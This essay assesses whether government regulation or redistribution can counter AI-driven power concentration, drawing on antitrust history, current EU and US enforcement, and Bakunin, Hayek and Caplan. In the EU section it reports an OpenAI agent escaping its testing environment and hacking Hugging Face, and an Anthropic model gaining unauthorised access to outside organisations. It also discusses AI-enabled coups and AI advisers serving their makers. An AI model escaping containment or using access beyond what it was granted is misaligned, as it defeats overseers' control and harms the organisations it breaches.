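# Can Government Regulation or Redistribution Counter AI-Driven Power Concentration? The Arguments and the Record of State Violence

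## AI-driven power concentration and the two proposed remedies

Advanced artificial intelligence may put economic, military and political power into very few hands. People who worry about this usually propose regulation or redistribution. Regulation means binding rules on what companies or agencies may build or do, enforced by inspection and penalties. Redistribution means state action that moves income, property or ownership from some people to others. Both remedies depend on governments, and a government strong enough to restrain the richest companies in the world may also be strong enough to oppress everyone. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that more oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The fear of officials has a historical basis. The Khmer Rouge,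 as the government of Cambodia, murdered a quarter of the country's people between 1975 and 1979.

Power concentration here means that a small group of executives, officials or both gains the ability to make most important decisions without effective checks. A check is effective if someone outside the group can stop a decision, as a court can when officials obey its orders, or a workforce can when nobody can replace it. Great wealth or a large market share does not meet this definition by itself. The world today is very unequal but still falls well short of it. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, yet no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

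### Three routes to concentrated power

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Their leaders have to persuade those people that the work is good, or at least tolerable. 80,000 Hours observes that AI systems able to do the work would remove the need to persuade anyone. Automation would also move income from wages to the owners of capital. Roughly half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals by setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then make further improvements.

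The profile describes three ways a lead in AI could turn into political control of a country.

One route towards power concentration is the seizure of existing institutions. Coups and corporate takeovers happen now, but they need many helpers, and mature democracies almost never suffer coups. A group with a large AI workforce might need very few helpers or none, either because it controls military systems (an AI-enabled coup) or because it is so much better at strategy and persuasion that others hand power over. A successful seizure would be a long step towards power concentration but would not meet the profile's definition of it, because no single institution today, including the strongest government, makes all the important decisions.

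Economic forces could also concentrate power without any illegal act. A company or country might grow so rich that it could influence existing institutions at will or simply ignore them. In the extreme version, it "outgrows the world" and ends up with over 99 per cent of resources. If an economy started with half of world output and its size relative to everyone else combined rose by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 48 years to reach 99 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, it would take fewer than 18. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. 80,000 Hours notes that the leader would have to begin with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from leaking abroad. Even without such dominance, officials would have less reason to care about voters if AI companies paid most of a government's revenue.

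The remaining route is interference with what people can know. Most people stand to lose from concentrated power, so they have reason to unite against it, and anyone seeking power has reason to prevent that. The interference could be deliberate, such as secrecy about what AI systems can do or lobbying campaigns tailored to each legislator. It could also be unplanned. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and people may come to depend on AI advisers that favour the interests of the firms that built them. This route is the least studied of the three, and the profile notes that some of the mechanisms it lists may never matter.

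Experts disagree about which route is most important. The routes also reinforce one another: wealth buys influence over officials, control of an institution brings wealth and information, and a confused public does not resist either. Redistribution acts mainly on the economic route. A generous monthly payment gives a household more money but no more say over who commands the army's AI systems, so a population could be comfortable and still politically powerless. Regulation can reach beyond the economic route through rules on audits, access and disclosure, but only if the regulators remain answerable to somebody.

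### Companies, states and alliances of the two

AI can concentrate power in a company, a state, or a partnership between the two, and the dilemma differs in each case.

In companies, power concentrates through scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a loop in which more data produces better models, better models attract more users, and those users supply more data, while the cost of training keeps newcomers out. A few people can also control a company without owning most of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) but hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single special share (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*,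 2026). A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The trust may be only a weak check on the founders, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule it. Still, this control extends to only one firm, which remains subject to courts and tax authorities and faces competitors.

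AI concentrates power in the state through surveillance and automated administration. Grey and Segerie point out that software which processes permits, benefits and penalties removes the discretion clerks used to have. This also removes the chance that a clerk will refuse, delay or leak. Regulation is an awkward remedy here because the state writes the rules it would have to accept.

An alliance between governments and AI firms may be the hardest case. Governments buy surveillance tools, and the sales give AI firms money and data to build better ones. In research on facial recognition that Grey and Segerie cite, firms that won government surveillance contracts raised their total software output by nearly half. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which the US government, fearing China, merges all American AI development under a secret council. The leading company takes three of the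 council's nine seats and supplies its computers and AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block a merger that would place 60 per cent of US computing power for AI in one firm, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal dies. A regulator exists throughout, but it depends on the company it regulates for information.

### What governments would do, and what would hold them back

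Redistribution covers measures so different that a single verdict on it would mean little.

- With cash transfers, such as pensions or a universal basic income, the state taxes some people and pays others. Ownership stays where it was.
- Taxes on capital take part of the return on assets, or a slice of the assets themselves each year. Owners keep control of what remains, though the state needs to know what they have.
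- Under public shareholding the government, often through a sovereign wealth fund, owns part of the companies and pays the returns to the public. Shares usually carry votes, so officials may gain a say in how the companies act.
- Confiscation takes property outright, without full payment and by force where owners resist.

Each step down this list gives the state more control and requires more coercion to obtain it. Democracies have paid pensions and taxed property for generations without mass killing, while the catastrophes of communist rule followed the seizure of land and grain. The history of confiscation is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of a monthly cheque, and the good record of pensions does not prove that a government could safely take over the AI industry.

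The safety of these measures also depends on the kind of government that carries them out. In a democracy, people can remove their rulers through free elections in which opponents may organise and speak. An autocracy is a regime whose rulers nobody can remove in that way, whether a party, an army or a family holds power. Checks and balances are separate from elections and allow one part of a state to stop another. A legislature can refuse money, a court can strike down an order, and a free press can expose what both would rather hide. An elected president who ignores judges and closes newspapers faces few checks, and may soon face no real election either. 80,000 Hours considers a full slide from democracy to dictatorship rare. It also notes that existing checks developed in a world that ran on human labour, and it doubts that they would hold if a few people commanded most labour.

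### How concentrated AI is now

A few companies pay for most of the hardware behind AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' own guidance for capital spending in 2026 and gets a total of $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. With Oracle included, capital spending from January to September was $556.9 billion, more than the five businesses generated in cash, according to a Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports that the same five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its newsletter gives the share as "about two-thirds". It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers,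 rely on these firms for nearly all their computing. Revenue figures for the two developers come from the companies themselves or from people close to them. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16.3 billion in its filing for the whole first half, which Nolan describes in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's growth may since have paused. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

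These sums are enormous for young companies but small relative to the world economy. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in around $68 billion a year, about a tenth of Walmart's sales, which equal only about 0.6 per cent of world output. The figures show that the industry has few owners and is hard to enter, but not that those owners can make society's decisions unchecked, so the case for alarm depends on where the trend leads.

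### Why power may stay dispersed

AI may not concentrate power, and competition is the most visible reason. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 and then recovered, partly by cutting prices aggressively. Such competition passes part of the gain to customers, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that cheap and widely available AI could even narrow the differences between people. Computing power is also less concentrated than the list of owners suggests. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top developers, though it expects that they may capture a much larger share within a few years.

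Open models could also help. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, which makes it harder for one company to ration access. But running a model at large scale still takes many chips, and the same few firms own most of them.

AI progress may also be slower, or level off at a lower point, than people worried about power concentration assume. If using AI to improve AI speeds up progress only weakly, followers might catch up and no developer would keep a long lead. Surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for the automation of all occupations only by 2116. People will also deploy an AI system less if they suspect that it does not reliably do what they want, and a would-be dictator has particular reason to worry that it might turn on him.

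The last reason is political. Voters, journalists, officials and most rich people hold power now, and they would all lose if one small group took over. 80,000 Hours accepts that the ordinary response of existing institutions might be enough to share the gains and prevent the worst abuses, but that response takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation and institutional timetables would barely speed up. For decision-makers, this would be like living through the past hundred years of invention while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If progress is gradual, the case for dispersal looks fairly strong, because copycat competitors and legislatures would both have time to react. If it is that fast, neither may react before a lead becomes permanent.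 Nobody can yet say which pace to expect. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but agrees that extreme concentration is far from guaranteed.

### Three positions on government

People who think AI-driven power concentration is dangerous enough to act on disagree about whether governments are the answer. Some argue that governments can restrain AI companies, and that only governments have both the legal authority and the force to do it. Others argue that a government with that much control over AI would itself become the dangerous elite, a small group, private or official, that could harm everyone else without anyone being able to stop it. A third group argues that governments look after people partly because they need their work and taxes, and may stop once AI supplies both.

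## The case that governments can restrain AI companies

The argument that governments can restrain AI companies begins with powers that nobody else has. A government can make a company hand over its records and make its executives testify under oath. It can fine the company, split it up or forbid it to release a product, and courts and police can enforce these orders. Customers can leave and employees can resign, but neither has a right to see how the company tests its models. A competitor can take the company's customers, but if AI rewards scale, that competitor may become just as powerful.

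Companies can also restrain themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies separately called for tighter rules on advanced AI and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. Supporters of regulation think such pauses show why a law is necessary. A company that pauses alone may lose business to rivals that carry on, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. A law would bind those rivals too, and the company could not repeal it.

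Supporters also argue that governments are more accountable than AI companies, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. *From risk to revolution* (Krasodomski, 2023) argues that wealth and power do not make a boardroom's decisions legitimate, and that decisions affecting people around the world should be made in the open. American voters may already have used their power to remove a government because of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. On 3 January 2027 the new majorities gain the power to subpoena companies. The poll is weak evidence of a mandate for any particular law, though, because it measured how much the subject mattered to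 voters and not what they wanted done.

On this view, governments can restrain AI companies without owning or running AI themselves. The power to block a model's release does not let a regulator use the model. Supporters therefore think governments can weaken the companies without making officials equally powerful.

### What the break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T changed

Two American cases show what a government can do to a company that dominates an essential industry.

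John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly 90 per cent of American oil around 1880. The federal government sued it in 1906 under the Sherman Act, the country's first antitrust law, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split it into 34 companies. The breakup ended central control of the business but did not make the owners poorer. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor company, so the same people at first owned all of them, and Rockefeller grew richer as the shares rose. The monopoly was also weakening before the ruling, as new oil fields and rivals such as Gulf and Texaco had cut Standard's share of refining to under two-thirds. Two of the largest successors merged in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

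AT&T ran most American local telephone lines and nearly all long-distance service, and employed about a million people. The Justice Department sued in 1974, the company settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone business, which became seven regional companies. Competitors in long distance could now reach customers on equal terms. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent to less than half by the end of the 1990s, and prices fell too. Local service remained a monopoly in each region. The regional companies later merged with one another, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

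The two cases support the claim that a democracy can force even its largest companies to break up. They give less support to the idea that a break-up disperses wealth. If a court separated a cloud business from an AI developer, for example, the shareholders of both might be as rich as before. The cases also took years. Standard Oil's lasted about five years from lawsuit to judgment, and AT&T's lasted more than nine from lawsuit to break-up. If AI fits a century of technological progress into a decade, a case as long as AT&T's would last through nearly all of it. Both companies also depended on large workforces, so neither could realistically defy a court. A company that had automated most of its work might be harder to coerce.

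Antitrust law can also make a company share its technology without breaking it up. In Digital Planet's *Big Tech's Stranglehold on Artificial Intelligence Must Be Regulated*, Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University points to an earlier 1956 settlement with AT&T's Bell System. The government left the company whole but required Bell Labs, its research arm, to license its patents to other businesses without charge, and Chakravorti credits this with a burst of innovation in several industries. He wants governments to use the threat of antitrust action similarly, to make technology companies share data and platforms while the AI market is still forming. Acting this early could solve the problem of delay, but it would mean acting against a company for dominance it might never achieve.

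### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has some of the strongest powers now in force. They cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Most of what providers must do from day to day is safety paperwork, such as risk assessments and incident reports, but the power to restrict access can shut a company out of a market of about 450 million people. The fines are less of a threat. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of sales, 3 per cent would come to about $2 billion, roughly a thousandth of the company's value.

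The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests followed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reporting. This is a small example of compulsion adding something to voluntary disclosure. Up to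 the start of December, such requests were the only known enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models.

It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, not those a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on the official's reading, the law has a gap that matters for power concentration. A company trying to build an unassailable lead might never sell its best model and instead use it internally for research or planning strategy, which a power to restrict sales would not affect.

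Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban hardly affects how powerful AI companies are.

The record of an older European law suggests that regulators with formal powers may impose few penalties. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under the Digital Services Act since April 2023. It has reached preliminary findings of a violation in 20 cases but has fined only three companies, a total of €870 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Critics call this timid. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more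 than fines. It recently closed one case after Meta promised to make illegal content easier to report. A count of fines misses such concessions, but a company seeking lasting control over an economy would have little reason to make them.

### American states and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies to the largest AI developers from 1 January 2027. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are paperwork duties with modest fines. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban in negotiations.

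Two California bills concern the people who check AI developers. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models. By offering certified developers some protection from lawsuits, it would have weakened one existing restraint on them. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. Neither original version gave officials the power to stop a release.

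Governments have so far acted more under older consumer law than under new AI law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and antitrust agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News confirmed this with the agency in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded that the company's executives testify, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according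 to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

After an investigation, the FTC can sue a company over unfair or deceptive practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain orders that change how the company operates. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built on its users' pictures. An order to delete a leading AI model would severely limit a company's power. But to obtain one, the FTC would have to show that the company had deceived or harmed consumers. A company could gain too much power while treating its customers honestly, and that would not break consumer law.

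### The White House Accord

President Trump's administration has mostly preferred making agreements with AI companies to compelling them. On 29 September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page accord, the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to oversee those controls, an outside auditor and review by a board committee (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

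The Accord consists of voluntary safety paperwork, which a company can stop doing. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for some of it. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier for outsiders to see whether the companies keep their promises. But the companies still choose and pay the auditors, and they face no stated penalty for missing a date.

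On 4 October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). For now it can only make recommendations, and it has 120 days to report to the president on subjects that include the risks of both AI and excessive regulation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, is also a vice chair of the force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He is therefore investigating two of the companies while helping to run a body that depends on their cooperation.

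Congress could turn some of these promises into law. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that it would override only weaker state laws. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe, which would come closest to the power that supporters of this position have in mind.

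### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it supervises. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal case, because an industry cares far more about its own rules than the public does and works harder to shape them. On this view, the calls for regulation from Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some suspicion. Large companies can afford audits that new rivals cannot, so strict rules could protect their position even if they are sincere in asking for them.

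Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is a recent example of a company with influence over officials. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Commerce Department officials also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, they continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump and Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it reinstated him 11 days after he left.

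Defenders of regulation can point out that in the same month the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. Members of both parties pushed for stricter controls. A company would also find it hard to capture every regulator at once, since it would have to win over Brussels, the FTC, the states and both parties in Congress. These are good arguments as long as the regulators are independent of one another and the press is free. The Commerce Department acted only after newspapers had published their findings, so the example is better evidence for outside scrutiny than for the department's own oversight.

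Having many regulators also has a drawback. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who says enforcement falls to many small, poorly funded bodies, each confined to one sector or territory, while the companies move easily across borders. Nemitz adds that governments buy surveillance tools from some of these companies and have their own reasons to keep secret how the tools work.

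### Dependence on the companies' expertise

Even an honest regulator may not understand what it regulates. Krasodomski notes that one index credited industry with 32 AI breakthroughs in 2022, universities with three and governments with none. He blames decades of outsourcing, which drained skill from the public sector and left governments dependent on their suppliers. Chakravorti favours strong regulation but concedes that policymakers will have to rely on the same companies to lead AI development. Officials may then accept a company's account of its own model because they have no way to check it.

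Krasodomski replies that governments can rebuild their own capacity. In ten days during the Covid pandemic, Togo built a digital cash transfer programme that served a quarter of the population. This shows that a small state can build software quickly, but a payment system is far easier to build than a leading AI model. A more modest reply is that regulators do not need to match the companies. Drug regulators approve medicines they could not have invented, because the manufacturer has to prove that a medicine works and is reasonably safe before selling it. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators could refuse to approve a model that its company cannot explain. But tests of AI models are much less settled than drug trials, whose methods scientists have refined for decades.

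Veitch thinks the problem is deeper than a shortage of skill. Law works by holding persons responsible, and he argues that autonomous AI systems are not persons, do not respond to punishment and increasingly act beyond their makers' control. He calls the result "a-legality", meaning that their actions cannot be classed as either legal or illegal. But the law can hold the developer responsible instead, as Clayton proposes, much as it does with a manufacturer whose machine injures someone. Veitch's argument is more convincing for agents that run on decentralised networks with no identifiable owner than for companies with offices, bank accounts and a stock market listing, and the fear of concentrated corporate power is mainly about such companies.

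### The failure to restrain private wealth

Sceptics also argue that democracies have failed to control the rich and so are unlikely to control people who will be richer still. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to the tax breaks that companies demand before they build data centres, which stand to cost American states and localities billions of dollars in revenue. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that market power is turning into power over the rules. He also sees large technology firms and populist politicians drifting together because courts and independent regulators stand in the way of both. He notes that Europe has the strictest rules but relies on foreign companies for its core AI infrastructure. Suppliers may not believe a government that threatens to shut them out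 when it cannot replace them.

Some of this is hard to dispute. Rockefeller, for example, came out of the break-up of Standard Oil richer. But restraining a company's conduct is a smaller task than reducing its owners' wealth, and democracies have a better record at it. The AI Now Institute itself reports that local campaigns led to a pause in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. The companies were very rich, but they needed land, water and permits, all of which public authorities controlled.

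The Nvidia case fits this distinction too. Huang had to lobby for months because his company could not sell its chips to China without the government's permission. Nvidia's wealth helped it win that permission, but officials could still have refused.

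## The case that the government itself becomes the dangerous elite

Officials could hold Nvidia back because they controlled something the company needed. That control is what worries people who think the government would itself become the dangerous elite. Their argument has four premises:

1. Only an authority stronger than the owners of advanced AI can restrain them.
2. To restrain them, that authority has to take control of the same AI.
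3. The officials who run it have interests of their own, which differ from the public's.
4. Once officials control the AI, nobody outside the government can stop them.

If all four are true, restraining the companies only replaces one dangerous elite with another that also has an army and the power to tax. The argument is much older than AI. Critics of socialism made it about land, factories and banks for more than a century.

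### Bakunin, Marx and Djilas

Karl Marx and his followers wanted workers to seize the state and use it to take over the economy. They expected the state to lose its power over people once classes had disappeared. In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin asked whom the workers would rule once they were the ruling class. He argued that forty million Germans could not all sit in the government, so a few would govern in their name. He predicted that even former workers would look down on ordinary workers as soon as they held office and would represent only themselves. He thought elections would make this worse by presenting minority rule as the will of the people.

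Bakunin expected a Marxist state to run banking, commerce, farming and even science, under engineers who would form a "new privileged political-scientific class". He thought experts were especially unfit to rule because they overrate their own knowledge. When Marxists said the dictatorship would be temporary, he replied that every dictatorship aims only to perpetuate itself.

Marx copied long passages of Bakunin's book into a notebook in 1874 and 1875 and answered them almost line by line. In these notes, first published in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, he points out that a trade union has an executive committee without being enslaved to it. He adds that Bakunin would lose his fear of domination if he knew anything about the manager of a workers' cooperative. Marx thought that officials dominate people only while society is divided into classes, and that once classes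 are gone, dividing public tasks becomes a business matter that gives nobody power over anyone else.

The cooperative is a good example, but it supports Bakunin's argument more than Marx's. Its manager is harmless because the members can dismiss him, or leave and work elsewhere. Soviet citizens could do neither, since the party chose the managers and the state owned nearly every workplace.

Milovan Djilas was a vice-president of communist Yugoslavia until the party removed him from its leadership in 1954, and he was in prison when an American publisher brought out his book *The New Class* in 1957. He argued that owning something means having the right to use it, profit from it and dispose of it. Party officials had all of these rights over nationalised property, even though the law said it belonged to the people. They decided who got the good jobs and houses, and they kept many of the best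 for themselves. In his view, abolishing private owners had therefore created a new owning class. If Djilas is right, the people who give AI systems their instructions would be the owners in practice, even if a law declared AI to be public property.

The history of communist states strongly supports the premise that officials have interests of their own. Bakunin went further and claimed that every state enslaves its people, even when its government is elected. But officials in democracies are also ambitious, and they still leave office when they lose elections, so self-interest leads to tyranny only where nobody can remove the officials who act on it.

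### Hayek on central planning

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek described how voting in a democracy could lead to a result similar to that of the revolution in Bakunin's account. He was writing in wartime Britain, where many intellectuals wanted the state to own industry and plan what it produced.

*Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (Caldwell, 2010) sets out the steps of the argument. Voters may agree that the economy needs a plan without agreeing on what should be in it. When parliament cannot settle the matter, people lose patience with it and want experts to decide. But whoever decides what the country produces also decides what people can buy and which jobs exist. Control of the plan then becomes the only power worth having, and it goes to whichever leader seems most able to get things done.

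Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* argues that moving power from private hands to public ones also increases it, because uniting powers that many people used to exercise separately creates a far greater power than any of them had. A worker who quarrels with an employer can try another if there are a hundred, but not if there is only one.

Hayek's chapter *Why the Worst Get on Top* argues that unscrupulous people would end up in charge. A would-be dictator needs a large group of followers who think alike. Hayek believed that educated people disagree more, so the largest such group would form around crude beliefs. It would grow by attracting people with weak convictions, and hatred of an enemy would unite it better than any positive programme. Once in power, the regime would have cruel jobs to fill. Decent people would avoid them, so a willingness to do terrible things would become a way to get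 promoted.

His point about education is doubtful, because German doctors joined the Nazi party at a higher rate than most other professions. His point about promotion is more convincing, but it applies much better to a secret police force than to a regulator, whose staff mostly read documents and go to court.

### Did the welfare state prove Hayek wrong?

High taxes and generous welfare have not led to dictatorship in Scandinavia, although many readers have taken Hayek to predict that they would. According to the OECD, taxes in 2023 came to about 43 per cent of GDP in Denmark and 41 per cent in both Sweden and Norway, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave Denmark 97 for that year, Sweden 99, Norway 98 and the United States 83. The economist Paul Samuelson made the same objection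 as early as 1964. He wrote that libertarians had told him Scandinavian freedom would not last, but that it had not yet ended.

These figures show that a state can collect and redistribute two-fifths of national income for decades without its officials becoming impossible to remove. The Nordic countries were democracies before their taxes rose so far, so the figures are not evidence that high taxes make a country free.

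In 1944 Hayek wrote that a society as rich as Britain could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom, and he saw a very strong case for state help with insurance against sickness and accidents. He objected to guaranteeing people the particular income they are used to or seem to deserve. He argued that if wages no longer reflect which work is needed, officials have to tell people where to work. By this distinction, an equal payment to everyone who loses work to AI would be safe, but a promise to preserve each lawyer's or programmer's old salary would not be, because officials would have to judge what each person deserved.

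Hayek's later warnings went further. Britain's Labour government, elected in 1945, nationalised about a fifth of the economy. In a foreword to the American paperback edition, Hayek (1956) conceded that six years of Labour had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. But he pointed out that in 1947 the government had restored its wartime power to direct workers into jobs, six months after telling Parliament that people in a democracy would not accept this in normal times. The government never used the power, he wrote, but people obey when they know that officials can compel them. He saw the real damage as a slow change in people's attitude to authority, which might take one or two generations. *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) warned that welfare measures could accumulate into central planning that no one had chosen.

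Hayek's slower prediction has also done badly, at least on the timetable he gave. Caldwell considers it unresolved, but seventy years is long enough for two generations, and the Nordic countries still hold free elections and leave most production to private companies. In Britain, Labour gave up the power to direct labour in 1950 and left office after losing the 1951 election.

Hayek's original claim is harder to test because, as Caldwell points out, no country has ever voted for full state ownership of production and then lived under it. Countries that did have full central planning, such as the Soviet Union and North Korea, were all dictatorships, which is what Hayek would expect. But they were dictatorships before they adopted central planning, so they can't be evidence that planning destroys a democracy.

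### Caplan on why totalitarian states ended

Past totalitarian governments, which tried to control almost every part of life, eventually fell or softened. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and China changed when the old leader died and a successor was unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the idea that such states collapsed because they worked so badly, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects starved. Successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out this knowledge by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

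Caplan therefore most fears two developments. One is technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters in the party or medicine that keeps a dictator alive. The other is a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. He gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. He admits that these estimates involve guesswork; they are mainly useful for showing how much his fear depends on the disappearance of rival states.

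The chapter barely mentions AI, but AI could affect both developments. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems running a government could preserve a dictator's values after his death, so that no reformer would succeed him. AI might also give one country enough of a lead to dominate the rest. Caplan doubted this when the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it to him, because he thought modern communications would spread a breakthrough to other countries before the first could dominate them. His doubt seems reasonable if rivals can copy an AI system within months, but less so if an intelligence explosion puts the leader years ahead.

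However, 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that a dictator who could never lose power would censor and torture less, since dictators do both partly to stay in power. This offers little reassurance because, by Caplan's account, the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes were trying to remake human nature and so used far more brutality than they needed to keep power.

### Nationalising AI development

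Even people who favour regulating AI accept part of the argument, and others besides 80,000 Hours warn that oversight of companies could help officials seize power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues for government powers over the most capable models, accepts that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse those powers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that remote switches for turning off chips could let an intruder take control of them, and that records of who uses computing power would attract people with bad intentions.

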